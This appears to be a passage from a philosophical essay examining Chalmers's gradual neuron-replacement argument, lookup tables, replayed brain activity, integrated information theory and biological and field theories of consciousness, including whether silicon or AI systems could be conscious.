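A better reply for someone with a biological theory is that some micro-level changes matter to experience but the ordinary turnover of molecules doesn't. Chalmers says that the only principled place to draw a line is at function. Mogensen's comparison of biological theories with water suggests another place. A glass of water still holds water after some molecules evaporate and others condense into it, but not after someone replaces the water with a different clear liquid. Similarly, a neuron is still a neuron after it replaces a worn-out protein with a fresh copy, but a chip put in its place isn't one.

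The line could also depend on whether a particular process continues. Pelczar quotes Block's observation that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly by converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back again. Turnover leaves that process running, but a digital link between two chips removes it.

Either line would be principled if there were a reason to draw it there other than to avoid Chalmers's conclusion. We have such a reason for water, because being H2O explains why it boils, freezes and dissolves things as it does. Nobody has yet given a comparable explanation of how converting electrical signals into chemical ones produces the experience of red. A defender of the biological theory can therefore reply that a principled line is possible, but still needs evidence for one.

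There is also a difference of scale. Suppose experience depends on the average of some chemical quantity across a circuit of 100 million neurons, and that the quantity fluctuates independently by 10 per cent in each neuron. The average then fluctuates by only

10% ÷ √100,000,000 = 0.001%.

Replacing every neuron with a chip might remove the chemical altogether. Someone could think that experience varies with the amount of this chemical and still expect turnover to make no noticeable difference. This defence doesn't cover quantities that rise and fall across the whole brain at once, such as temperature or the level of a hormone. But those usually change how neurons function too, so the person might be able to report the effect.

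The argument from turnover is not a problem for opponents of organizational invariance who think any experience requires living tissue, because turnover never turns a neuron into anything else. It is more of a problem for opponents who defend inverted qualia. If neurons produce red and matching chips produce blue, some physical difference between them must be responsible, and these opponents have to explain why neurons never vary enough in that respect to change the colours a person experiences.

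### Running the replacement backwards

All these operations begin with a living brain. In *Asymmetrical replacement and the limits of functionalism* (2026), Gao instead begins with a silicon system and gradually replaces its parts with living neurons. Gao uses this reversed operation to challenge optimism about mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Gradual replacement is often thought to be the most promising way to upload someone without ending their consciousness or identity. Gao argues that preserving functional organization doesn't guarantee that consciousness and identity survive.

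When chips replace neurons, we ask how experience could disappear. When neurons replace chips, someone who thinks the silicon system has no experience will ask how experience could appear. In either direction, replacing one unit seems too small a change to make the difference. But if keeping the organization the same always preserved the presence or absence of experience, the first operation would end with a conscious silicon brain and the second with a living brain that experiences nothing. The second result is absurd, since a living brain that works normally is conscious.

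Yet forward and reverse replacement can pass through the same brains in opposite orders. If a brain's experience depends only on its current state, the direction can't affect which stages have experience. Any difference in what we conclude about the two directions must then come from what we assume about the starting point. The alternative is that a brain's experience depends on its past, which is the loophole about history again.

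Chalmers does make such an assumption, but it is a safe one. His premises about fading and sudden stops imply that if the living brain has rich experience, so does its silicon isomorph. Everyone in the dispute accepts that the living brain has rich experience, and nobody has comparable evidence that the silicon system lacks it. Reversing the series therefore doesn't refute him. Joe is still in the middle of the series, and on the doubter's view he is just as wrong as before, although now his experience is brightening while he insists that it was vivid all along.

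The reversal is a stronger objection to the simpler argument that experience must survive because nothing functional has changed. That argument assumes that experience is present at the start and that the operation only has to leave it undisturbed. The reversed operation starts with the silicon system. If that system has no experience, there is nothing to preserve, and the operation ends with a conscious person who seems to remember a life of experiences that never took place. Someone who finds this incredible needs a reason that doesn't assume the silicon system was conscious, and the obvious candidate is Chalmers's premise about how wrong people can be about their own experience.

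How far that premise can move a doubter depends on what the doubter already believes. Chalmers's premises together imply that the silicon isomorph is conscious, so someone who gives that conclusion a 20 per cent chance can consistently give the premises at most a 20 per cent chance of all being true. Chalmers hopes that the premises are plausible enough to raise the doubter's confidence in the conclusion, but someone who starts out doubting that the isomorph is conscious can just as consistently lower their confidence in the premises.

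## Larger units, lookup tables and replayed activity

Each of Chalmers's chips replaces one neuron, so the finished silicon brain has as many parts as the original, connected in the same way. Interface equivalence doesn't require this. A surgeon could replace two neighbouring neurons with a single unit that affects the surrounding cells as the pair did. The unit would not need to reproduce the signals that used to pass between the two neurons.

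The proof that matched parts make a matched brain works for parts of any size, from a unit that replaces a thousand neurons to one that replaces a hemisphere or the whole brain. A whole-brain unit connects to the body only through the nerves and blood vessels that enter and leave the head, so it only has to make the body behave as before for any sensory input. The patient would give the same reports whether the unit contained a copy of the old network or something entirely different. The argument's first three steps therefore hold for any device with the right behaviour. The last step, from reports to experience, becomes harder to justify as the unit grows, because more of the brain's original structure may be lost.

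### Block's machine

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses by searching a list. Its programmers start with every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour, a huge but finite number. They keep the strings in which every second sentence is a sensible reply, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. A tidier version stores one reply to each possible remark, so that the conversations form a tree and the machine follows a path down it.

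This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, it has only retrieved one that a programmer thought of. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. By "intelligence" he means having any thought or reason at all, and in a note he says the machine has no mental states, which would rule out experience too.

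The machine could do more than type. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, so the number of possible sequences in a given time is finite too. Programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence, and the resulting table could run a robot that behaved like a person in every situation. Such a table could also be the unit that replaces the patient's whole brain.

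Block claims only that looking up stored replies is one way of producing sensible behaviour without thought. He would still count Martians as intelligent even if their psychology turned out to be very different from ours. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour disqualifies it, rather than its inner processes. It is hard to see how that argument could apply to the table in the skull, which produces exactly the behaviour the patient's brain would have produced.

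### How big a table has to be

Block supposes, arbitrarily, that English has 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation of 100 sentences could then be any of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. Size matters more for Chalmers's principle, which is about what the laws of nature permit. If those laws rule out a lookup table for a whole brain, such a table can't be a counterexample to the principle.

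Even a table for one neuron can be enormous. Suppose a neuron has one input line, rather than the thousands that real neurons have, and that line either carries a spike or doesn't in each millisecond. If the neuron's response depends on the last 100 milliseconds, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, so the table needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰ entries. Storing each entry in one atom of silicon would take about 59 tonnes of silicon. Every extra millisecond doubles the number of entries, and a table covering 167 milliseconds would have more entries than the Earth has atoms.

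However, a table can list the neuron's states instead of its histories. For each state and input, it gives an output and the next state. Unit B, which copies its inputs but gives the wrong output on the 51st consecutive 1, has 51 states and two possible inputs, so 102 entries describe it completely. A table of histories would need 2⁵¹ entries, about 2.3 × 10¹⁵, to cover 51 steps. If a neuron has a manageable number of distinguishable states, a table of states could probably handle its signals, though the unit would still need other equipment for gases and electric fields.

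If a lookup table can replace one neuron, it seems that tables can replace all of them. The brain would then be 86 billion tables that exchange signals as the neurons did. Its organization at the level of neurons would be unchanged, so Chalmers's principle implies that its experience would be unchanged too. This is less strange than it sounds, because a chip's designers can compute its response from a formula or store the answers in advance. Someone who already accepts that chips can replace neurons without changing experience would find it odd if a headache depended on which method the designers chose.

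If ten neurons have 1,000 states each, separate tables for them need 10,000 rows in total, while a single merged table needs a row for every combination of states, or 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ rows. Replacing neurons one at a time leaves the tables separate, so it never produces Block's machine, even if the surgeons replace every neuron. They would also have to merge the units, and each merger removes some of the interaction between parts.

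### Where the answers came from

Yudkowsky calls a table for a whole brain a Giant Lookup Table. A table of all conversations of twenty ten-word remarks, using a vocabulary of 850 English words, would have 850²⁰⁰ entries, or about 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵. He couldn't recall anyone claiming that such a table would be conscious, though a reader replied that he had no problem with the idea. A functionalist in Yudkowsky's essay says the problem is that the table has "the wrong pattern of levers", not that it might be made of levers. For example, nothing in it forms beliefs about its own beliefs.

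Yudkowsky also asks where the table came from. Almost every possible table would produce gibberish, so one that produces sensible talk about consciousness needs an explanation. The obvious way to fill the table is to simulate a person's brain under every possible sequence of inputs and record the responses. In Yudkowsky's view, this would create a vast number of people, some in extreme pain, before the table was ever used, and its answers would be copies of what those people said. If engineers instead generated tables at random and picked one whose answers resembled a person's, he thinks the consciousness would be in whatever did the picking.

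Suppose a philosopher says the right table turned up by pure chance. Yudkowsky first answers that the philosopher picked the table by specifying the case. But if it really happened by chance, he thinks the table wouldn't be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. Block similarly says his machine would lack intelligence even if a cosmic accident had produced it instead of clever programmers, because its processing is so elementary.

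The table's history can explain why its outputs mention experience, but both writers judge whether it has a mind by its internal workings. History does distinguish a table for one neuron from a table for the whole brain. Engineers can fill a neuron's table by studying that neuron, without anyone composing the sentence "my head hurts" in advance. The sentence first appears when billions of these tables exchange signals. A whole-brain table must already contain the sentence, or instructions for producing it, before the patient's head starts to hurt. Block's complaint about the pun therefore applies only to the whole-brain table.

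### Whether a fine enough grain excludes the table

Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to fix behavioural dispositions, but that doesn't clearly rule out the lookup table. We can describe the patient's whole brain as one component with an enormous number of states and a rule that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. This description determines what the patient would do in any circumstances, so it meets Chalmers's condition. We can describe the table in the same way, treating its place in the tree of stored responses as its state. Suppose for simplicity that both are deterministic and that we consider only the period the table covers. If we merge the states that no test can distinguish, the brain and the table reduce to the same smallest machine. They are then functional isomorphs at a grain that determines behaviour, so the principle, read literally, implies that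 the table has the patient's headache.

Chalmers surely doesn't intend this. He usually discusses neurons, and could require that level of description. But he would then need a reason other than behaviour to stop there, since a description with one component already accounts for all the behaviour. Someone with a biological theory will want to go further down, to ion channels or particular molecules. The natural reason is that experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another between input and output. This is plausible, and it excludes Block's tree of replies, but it is a further premise about internal causal structure.

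Other theories of consciousness have the same gap. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its specialized processes. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) points out that if a workspace is purely functional, a giant lookup table could implement one. Nobody yet has a principled way to say which patterns of input and output would show that a table had implemented a workspace.

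*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) presents theorists with a dilemma. Suppose a lookup table replaces some system and gives all the same responses. If a theory's verdict about consciousness then changes, it no longer fits the behavioural evidence, and the paper counts the theory as falsified. If the verdict stays the same whatever is inside, the theory only restates the behavioural evidence and is trivial. The first half of the dilemma assumes that a table's reports are as trustworthy as a person's. People who distrust Joe's reports have no reason to accept that, and they have even more reason to distrust a table, because its answers were stored before anyone asked the questions.

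### One homunculus does all the work

Chalmers also considers a merger, in which homunculi replace the neurons, as in Cuda's story, and then gradually "double up". Each takes over a colleague's job as well as its own and keeps a written record of the state of every component it looks after. Eventually a single homunculus runs everything. Chalmers thinks the system would still have experiences if the causal organization survived, even if only among marks on paper. In his view, the experiences wouldn't belong to the homunculus, who only helps one mark lead to another.

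At one record a second, the homunculus would take about 2,700 years to update 86 billion records once. If each update covered a millisecond, one second of the patient's life would take 2.7 million years. The homunculus would be too slow to serve as a replacement unit in a living body, but the principle is about organization, and Chalmers thinks a change of speed is unlikely to change experience.

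The homunculus resembles Block's machine, since each is a single agent following stored instructions. But the homunculus keeps a separate record for every neuron. If someone altered one mark in a neuron's record, the homunculus would write something different for the neurons connected to it, and the patient might eventually say something different. Block's tree of replies has no marks that stand for neurons. If the homunculus threw away the records and worked from the tree, the patient would behave the same way, but the organization at the level of neurons would be gone.

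In an intermediate case, the homunculus keeps all 86 billion marks but stops working out the next value of each one separately. Instead, it finds the entire row of marks in a huge book and copies out the row printed beside it. Each mark still depends on the earlier marks exactly as the neurons' states depended on one another, so this seems to satisfy Chalmers's definition of functional organization, even though a single lookup now determines every mark. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* notes that two systems can go through the same overall sequence of states while their components interact in very different ways. If that difference matters to experience, Chalmers needs to say how the dependence must come about, as well as what depends on what.

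The philosopher William Lycan objected that a robot run by a crowd of little people seems mindless only because we are looking too closely. If we shrank and stood inside someone's sensory cortex, we would see only molecules bouncing about, and experience would seem just as unlikely there. Block, who was arguing against functionalism, replied with a robot run by a single homunculus, so that there is no crowd to distract us. He nevertheless accepts that some systems run by homunculi are intelligent, but thinks others are not, because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among our mental states. Chalmers could use much the same test to exclude the lookup table, although Block doubts that passing it would guarantee experience.

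### Replaying a recorded brain

A lookup table has every response the brain would have given but none of its neurons. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, imagine keeping the neurons and their activity while removing their influence on one another. Their thought experiment updates Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain*. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every spike in every neuron. Three manipulations follow:

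1. **Replay.** Electrodes force each neuron's voltage to follow the recording and override all its other inputs. If neuron *a* made neuron *b* fire during the recording, both now fire at the same times as before, but the equipment causes both spikes. The neurons that control the finger fire too, so the participant presses the button.
2. **Disconnection.** Light blocks the receptors at every synapse in the brain, so no neuron can affect another. The replay continues, and every spike occurs on time.
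3. **Removal.** Surgeons cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive and move it away while the replay continues in both pieces. They can go on cutting until the brain consists of single neurons scattered about the world.

At each stage, Gidon and colleagues ask whether the participant still experiences green. If the experience ends when the replay begins, the same spikes in the same neurons can occur with or without the experience. If it survives the replay but ends when the synapses are blocked, synapses must matter in some way other than by making neurons fire. If it ends only at the surgery, it is puzzling that cutting the neurons apart matters when blocking every synapse didn't. And if it survives every stage, neurons on different continents can jointly produce an experience of green without ever affecting one another.

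The same questions would arise if the recording included calcium levels, transmitter release and the activity of glia as well as spikes.

Gidon and colleagues find that several theories give no clear reason to deny consciousness at any stage. On Lamme's theory, for example, visual experience depends on feedback between areas of the cortex. If feedback matters because it makes certain neurons fire, the equipment can make them fire instead. But theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field allow for it to change when surgeons move the tissue, and integrated information theory implies that it is lost as soon as the replay begins.

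Someone who accepts organizational invariance also has a reason to doubt that the experience survives the replay. Neuron *b* would now fire even if neuron *a* didn't, so the brain no longer has the same functional organization. Gidon and colleagues observe that Pylyshyn's chips preserve cause and effect among the parts but remove the biology, while the first two stages of their own experiment do the opposite. A biological theorist may therefore be more willing to say that the participant still sees green. Searle, for instance, could say that the relevant causal powers lie in how a spike travels along an axon, which the replay leaves intact.

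Gidon and colleagues also point out that a heart would still pump blood if the activity of every muscle cell in it were replayed, and they ask why a brain should be different. A functionalist can answer that pumping consists of certain movements, whatever causes them, while seeing consists partly of some processes influencing others. This answer is coherent, but it assumes the functionalist view of seeing.

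In a follow-up paper, *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), Gidon, Aru and Larkum simulated a simple computation in an artificial subject's "brain", recorded its activity and replayed it. They found a special case in which the replay did not affect the ongoing activity. Something similar could happen with the electrodes, which inject current only to correct a mismatch between a neuron's voltage and the recording. If the participant sees the same green light again and, ignoring noise, every neuron does what it did before, the electrodes inject no current and the neurons make one another fire as usual. But had the light been red, the electrodes would have imposed the green pattern. A functionalist who thinks that replay removes experience must therefore say whether electrodes that inject no current can remove it too.

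### Responses the system never gives

Philosophers call such unrealized alternatives counterfactuals. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) argues, against Chalmers, that they can't affect experience. Bishop begins with an argument from Putnam (1988). Suppose a program without input goes through the states q₁, q₂, q₃, q₁, q₂, q₃, while a simple counter counts from 1 to 6. If we label 1 and 4 "q₁", 2 and 5 "q₂", and 3 and 6 "q₃", the counter goes through the program's states in the right order. With suitable labels, so does almost any physical object, including a rock. Chalmers objects that the rock matches only one run of a program. To implement a program that takes input, it would also have to respond correctly if the input were different.

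Bishop imagines a robot, R1, that has the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious being and looks at a red square the whole time. A second robot, R2, goes through the same series of states but has no transitions to any others. Engineers turn R1 into R2 by deleting, one by one, the transitions that R1 would have made only if it had seen something else. If R1 sees bright red and R2 sees nothing, the experience must change along the way, even though none of the deleted transitions would have occurred. Bishop finds this as implausible as Chalmers finds fading qualia. He concludes that if R1 sees red, so does R2, and so does a rock whose states are labelled the right way. He takes this to refute functionalism.

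The same procedure turns a lookup table into a recording. If engineers delete every entry that the table won't need during a particular conversation, only the table's side of that conversation remains.

Chalmers's reply, quoted in Mallah's *The partial brain thought experiment*, is that the deletions plausibly destroy the robot's beliefs little by little, so no robot in the series need be fully rational and badly wrong about its experience. Bishop had tried to block this kind of reply by imagining a fault that makes R1's camera always deliver a picture of a red square. R1 then no longer responds to what is in front of it, like R2, but its program is unchanged, and Bishop thinks its experience would be unchanged too. Chalmers answers that what matters is whether the cognitive processes themselves would respond differently to different signals, as a blind person's would and a clockwork robot's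 would not. This seems right, and it shows that the faulty camera is a poor model of the deletions.

Mallah thinks the reply about beliefs is reasonable but says Chalmers's opponents can use it too. If deleting unused transitions can destroy beliefs without changing anything the robot says, a dualist may hold that replacing neurons with silicon also destroys beliefs. Chalmers can point out that the deletions, unlike the replacement, change the functional organization. But that helps only if beliefs depend on functional organization, which this dualist denies.

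Mallah also describes a case in which beliefs survive. Surgeons remove part of a brain and feed the rest exactly the signals the missing part would have sent. Suppose the person is adding 23 and 45, and the surgeons have removed the part that handles the units digit. The remaining brain thinks "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_", with nothing to carry, and has no way to discover that anything is missing. Similarly, if the visual system is gone but the parts that form beliefs about experience remain, the person will believe they can see. Mallah is a functionalist, but he concludes that a conscious being can be badly wrong about its own experience and that the fading qualia argument therefore rests on a mistake.

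Chalmers could reply that this person is functionally impaired, since they would still report red if someone held up a blue card. But if nobody does, the parts of the brain that form the judgment work perfectly and receive normal signals throughout. If such a person can be wrong about seeing red, it is less surprising that Joe could be wrong too. Chalmers can still restrict his premise to people with no functional impairment, but then he again faces Block's question of why only a functional impairment should excuse the error.

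*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) suggests that the responses a system would have given to other inputs count only if they belong to components that are active in the actual process. This addresses a puzzle that the philosopher Tim Maudlin published in 1989 about a machine called Olympia. Olympia completes one particular run by a trivial mechanism, with extra machinery attached that would take over if the input changed. The extra machinery means that Olympia would have carried out the right computation for other inputs too, but it is hard to believe that parts that never move could make it conscious. A neuron seems to meet the paper's condition, because the same membrane that fires in response to one input would have stayed quiet in response to another. Olympia's extra machinery doesn't meet it because it is idle during the run, and a replayed brain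 lacks the alternative responses altogether.

This condition would apparently exclude Block's machine too, because it leaves nearly all its entries unread during any given conversation. But a lookup table that replaces a single neuron also leaves nearly all its entries unread. If unread entries are idle machinery, then 86 billion small tables don't reproduce the organization that matters, even though each responds to inputs exactly as its neuron would. If they aren't idle, because each table works as a single component, then the same reasoning applies to one table that replaces the whole brain. A defender of the small tables could say that a neuron is the largest part whose inner workings make no difference to experience, but would then have to explain why inner workings matter in anything larger.

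## Theories on which the hidden difference matters

Anyone who accepts a lookup table in place of a neuron but not in place of a whole brain has to explain which inner workings matter to experience. Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives an exact answer. It implies that two systems can behave alike in every situation and still differ in experience. Some biological theories, some theories based on electromagnetic fields, and a recent form of idealism imply the same.

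### Cause and effect inside the system

*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) explains that IIT starts with experience instead of the brain. Its defenders list properties they think every experience has, such as existing for its own subject and being a single whole with definite limits. They then look for a physical counterpart to each. They argue that if experience exists for its subject, its physical basis must have effects on itself, and that if experience is a single whole, those effects must belong to the whole and not just to separate parts.

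The theory describes a system as a set of units, each on or off, with a table giving the probability that each state of the whole system leads to each other state. In principle, an experimenter would fill in this table by putting the system into every possible state and observing what follows. The table therefore includes what the units would do in states they may never enter, so a neuron that stays silent can contribute as much as one that fires.

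The theorist tests whether the system is a single whole by cutting it in two on paper and calculating how much of its power over its own past and future states is lost. The loss from the least damaging cut is the system's integrated information, φ. Suppose units A and B each copy the other's last state. Cutting the link in either direction makes a difference, so φ is above zero. If B copies A but A takes its state only from outside, there is no link from B to A, so a cut in that direction removes nothing and φ is zero. φ is also zero for any purely feed-forward system, in which signals never return to a unit they have already passed through.

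Overlapping sets of units can all have some integrated information (φ), but according to IIT only the set with the highest φ, called a complex, has experience. A further quantity, Φ, measures how much experience there is by adding up the causes and effects that the parts of the complex specify and the ways these overlap. The pattern of causes and effects determines what the experience is like.

These definitions don't mention neurons, so they don't rule out silicon. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a defence of the theory, an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes IIT as an "intrinsic causal-structure functionalism". Two systems with the same cause-effect structure have the same experience, whatever they are made of. They will also carry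 out the same computations, but two systems can carry out the same computations without having the same cause-effect structure.

This sounds close to organizational invariance, and the two agree about some replacement units, but they can disagree because of what is inside the unit. Marshall and colleagues allow a group of small parts, such as those of a neuron, to count as one larger unit only if the group is itself an irreducible whole. Suppose one chip matches a neuron using components that all affect one another, and a second matches it using a miniature processor whose components mostly pass signals forward. Both chips affect the rest of the brain in the same way, so a description at the level of neurons doesn't distinguish them. On IIT, the first chip might take the neuron's place in the complex while the second counts only as separate fragments. The micro-level difference that matters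 is therefore how the unit's parts affect one another, and chemistry matters only through its effect on this.

### A computer of 117 units

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) worked out a complete example comparing a network of four logic gates with a very basic stored-program computer that simulates it. The computer uses 117 units to go through the same sequence of states as the network from any starting point. Tononi and colleagues report in *Only what exists can cause* (2022) that the four gates form an irreducible system, but the computer as a whole has a φ of zero. On this theory, the computer is a collection of tiny entities rather than a single one.

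Findlay and colleagues also show that the result doesn't depend on what the four gates do. Loading a different program changes which network the computer simulates, but the computer remains fragmented. They conclude that a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating every neuron, without reproducing the person's experience.

The example shows what follows from IIT, and someone who rejects the theory can accept all the numbers. It also shows where defenders of IIT disagree with Chalmers. The computer's memory records whether each of the four gates is on, and each record depends on earlier ones in the same way the gates' states did. Chalmers thinks experience would survive in the similar case of a homunculus who keeps a written record for every neuron. Defenders of IIT think it matters that the records affect one another only through a processor that handles them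 a little at a time.

Tononi and Christof Koch had already applied this reasoning to whole brains in *Consciousness* (2014). A computer simulation of a giant star doesn't bend the space-time around the computer, and they think a simulation of a brain likewise has only simulated integration. The computer has a real causal structure of its own, but in their view it is the wrong kind for experience.

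A simulated kidney doesn't clean anyone's blood, but a dialysis machine does. The simulated kidney is a better comparison for a simulation that runs by itself than for a replacement unit, which is more like the dialysis machine because it really makes the neighbouring cells fire. IIT's defenders therefore also need to claim that the causes *within* the unit, or among many units, have to be of the right kind.

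### Replacing Tononi's neurons

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, tests this claim with a thought experiment in which tiny robots replace Tononi's neurons one by one without his knowledge. Each robot sends the signals it receives to an external computer, which simulates the neuron and sends back the response. As the robots replace more neurons, the computer also takes over the connections between them, so the physical feedback loops that gave the brain its high Φ disappear. Shanahan uses an external computer because chips wired together like neurons might have preserved those loops.

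Shanahan calls the result Twin Tononi. The twin still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan of his own head. He can refuse to believe the scan, stop claiming to be conscious, or give up his view that a simulated brain has no experience. Shanahan thinks he will choose the last, because the original Tononi regards his own consciousness as the one thing he knows for certain, and the twin reasons the same way. To keep IIT, the original must say that his twin is wrong about being conscious.

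In a nastier version, someone tortures the twin and then switches the original neurons back on. Tononi remembers the torture and complains. He could explain his complaint by saying that the memory is false but unpleasant, so Shanahan offers him $10,000 to go through it again, but with the memory erased before the neurons are switched back on. If IIT is right, nobody will suffer. Shanahan doubts that even the theory's most dedicated supporter would accept the offer.

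A supporter who is 90 per cent sure of IIT would still face a one in ten chance of real torture and could sensibly turn down far more than $10,000, so refusing would not show that they secretly reject the theory. The case is better evidence that nobody should be certain about IIT than that IIT is false.

Shanahan's more serious objection is about self-knowledge. If people are conscious because their brains have high Φ, then high Φ should play some part in their saying that they are conscious. Shanahan imagines a machine for which this is true because it scans systems, calculates their Φ and announces the result. If engineers rebuilt it with low Φ and pointed it at itself, it would correctly announce that it wasn't conscious. But people don't calculate the Φ of their brains before claiming to be conscious. Tononi and his twin make the claim through matching chains of cause and effect, and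 the amount of Φ makes no difference in either chain.

Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, uses a similar set-up to turn Chalmers's arguments against IIT. Robots in the brain still act on neighbouring cells, but they hand their calculations over by radio to a feed-forward program on a conventional computer. IIT implies that Φ then falls to zero while behaviour stays the same, so the patient's experience must fade or stop. If a switch alternates between the neurons and the program, parts of the patient's experience come and go unnoticed. Cerullo thinks this is especially awkward for a theory that treats the unity of experience as an axiom.

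Cerullo describes a patient who is aware that experience is fading but can't say so. Searle's trapped patient is in the same position, so Chalmers's reply to Searle applies here too. The objection is stronger if the patient still believes that all is well. It then depends on the premise that a rational, conscious person can't be so wrong about their own experience, and a defender of IIT can reject that premise for the reasons Block and Schwitzgebel give.

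Shanahan takes IIT to predict that experience would fade gradually. But experience might also change abruptly, because the theory assigns it only to the set of units with the highest φ, and replacing one more neuron could give a different set the highest φ. Cerullo cites Schwitzgebel's objection that, under the same rule, a person would immediately lose consciousness if a tiny conscious organism became part of their brain and the brain and organism together formed a larger conscious entity. Chalmers finds such sudden endings close to bizarre. In IIT they at least follow from a general rule instead of a special threshold for neurons, though anyone who shares Chalmers's reaction will count that against the rule.

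### Living tissue

Defenders of biological theories make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that no artificial part could do everything a neuron does. The second is that even a part that did would lack something experience requires. Cao's inventory of what neurons do supports the first claim, but only the second conflicts with organizational invariance. Mogensen defends the second against the objection that it implies Joe is absurdly mistaken about his own experience.

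A living cell takes in energy and materials, maintains a boundary and continually rebuilds itself. Godfrey-Smith thinks minds grew out of this metabolic activity, which gives an organism its own point of view. He also emphasizes large-scale activity in the brain that occurs alongside the signals between individual cells. This includes electrical rhythms that spread across great numbers of cells, which a computer can represent without having such rhythms itself.

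During a replacement, these two features would disappear at different times. Each chip ends the metabolism of one cell, so living activity declines steadily. The large-scale activity needn't decline while living cells remain nearby, because a fully matched chip must produce its share of the electric field. But once chips are next to one another, Chalmers lets digital links carry whatever passed between them, so the field inside the silicon region is no longer needed. Someone who thinks experience depends on large-scale activity could therefore hold that experience survives the replacement of every neuron and ends only when engineers simplify the links.

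Seth calls his position biological naturalism. On his account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, and its most basic predictions are about the body, because they help keep heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry within safe limits. Emotion and the sense of being a self develop from this regulation. He thinks the regulation extends into the metabolism of individual cells, and that no clear line separates the part of a brain that computes from the part that merely stays alive.

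That is a good reason to expect trouble in copying a neuron's function, but it gives less support to the second claim. Chalmers's patient still has a living body, which would die if the silicon brain stopped regulating it. To deny that this patient has experience, Seth needs to say that the brain's own cells must also be struggling to stay alive, and that regulating a living body isn't enough.

Block's 2025 paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* distinguishes the computational roles that brain states play from the biological mechanisms that fill those roles. Neuron replacement keeps the roles but removes the mechanisms. Most current theories of consciousness are about roles, and Block argues that they neglect the possibility that the mechanisms are necessary. An advanced AI system is a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if roles matter most, but a worse one if mechanisms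 do.

Block considers it a serious possibility, but not an established fact, that consciousness requires the biological mechanisms. According to Pober and Schwitzgebel in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, he also thinks that similarity to humans, at the right level of functional or biological detail, is the only sufficient ground for attributing consciousness to anything nonhuman. A silicon brain would resemble ours functionally but not biologically, so his position explains why we should be unsure whether it is conscious, but it doesn't tell us which similarity matters.

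### Fields and idealism

Field theorists locate experience in the brain's electromagnetic field. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* compares one such account, CEMI field theory, with IIT. In IIT, a network of causal links among units integrates information, whereas in CEMI the field does, because it extends through a region of the brain all at once and combines the contributions of many neurons. Parra goes further and suggests that the fundamental fields of physics are fields of experience.

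On a field theory, chips that reproduced the field might preserve experience, but chips that communicated by shielded wires would not. The second prediction contradicts organizational invariance only if the shielded chips do everything the field did. If the field affects neurons in ways that no wiring could imitate, behaviour will change and the chips won't count as matched.

Idealists think experience is more fundamental than matter. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, defend a version they call biological idealism. They compare reality to an ocean and a conscious subject to a whirlpool in it, made of the same water but keeping itself distinct. From outside, they think, such a subject looks like a living organism that produces its own parts and maintains its own boundary, a process biologists call autopoiesis. On their view, a machine that produced itself this way from some other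 material would qualify as a subject, but a chip made in a factory doesn't.

They accept that the chip could copy the neuron's function perfectly, but they predict that the patient would still experience growing depersonalization. Thoughts would feel mechanical or foreign, and eventually nobody would be left to have them, though the body would go on speaking as before. As partial evidence, they point to people with artificial limbs. Between 90 and 98 per cent of amputees feel a phantom limb, and one user described a prosthesis as "fitting a dead thing to your live body".

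This evidence has a simpler explanation. An ordinary artificial leg doesn't send the brain the signals that a living leg would, so it doesn't match a living leg at the interface, and its users can say that it feels strange. Bekkers and Ciaunica also cite work in which surgeons redirected nerves to improve communication with a prosthesis, after which the brain's responses became more natural. They attribute the improvement to the living tissue, but better signals would explain it equally well.

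Bekkers and Ciaunica say their prediction could be refuted by someone whose behaviour and reports didn't change after complete replacement. But they also predict that behaviour, which includes reports, would stay the same. As with Schneider's chip test, a patient with matched chips will report no change whether or not the theory is true, and a report of a change would show only that a chip didn't match.

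### If reports can't reveal the hidden factor

The same difficulty affects every theory on which matched systems differ in experience. Joe's reports can't show whether his experience has survived, and the problem extends to readers with ordinary neurons. They would say "I am conscious" just as firmly if chips had replaced their neurons overnight, so saying it seems to be no evidence that they have the special factor.

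Derek Shiller raised a version of this problem in a comment on Parra's post, which suggests that quantum effects may be important to consciousness. People's beliefs about consciousness affect large-scale events, such as what they say and write. If the truth about consciousness consists of quantum effects, and beliefs respond to that truth, those effects must influence the brain in a very specific way. Shiller saw no obvious mechanism for this. Without one, people would hold the same beliefs about consciousness whatever the truth was, which he found deeply unintuitive.

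Parra replied that fundamental physics is extremely complicated, so the mechanism probably won't be obvious. He suggested that quantum entanglement, in which particles share a joint state, might bind the parts of an experience together. This doesn't answer Shiller, because a physical state could unify an experience without causing anyone to believe that it is unified. Parra would need to show how entanglement leads to that belief.

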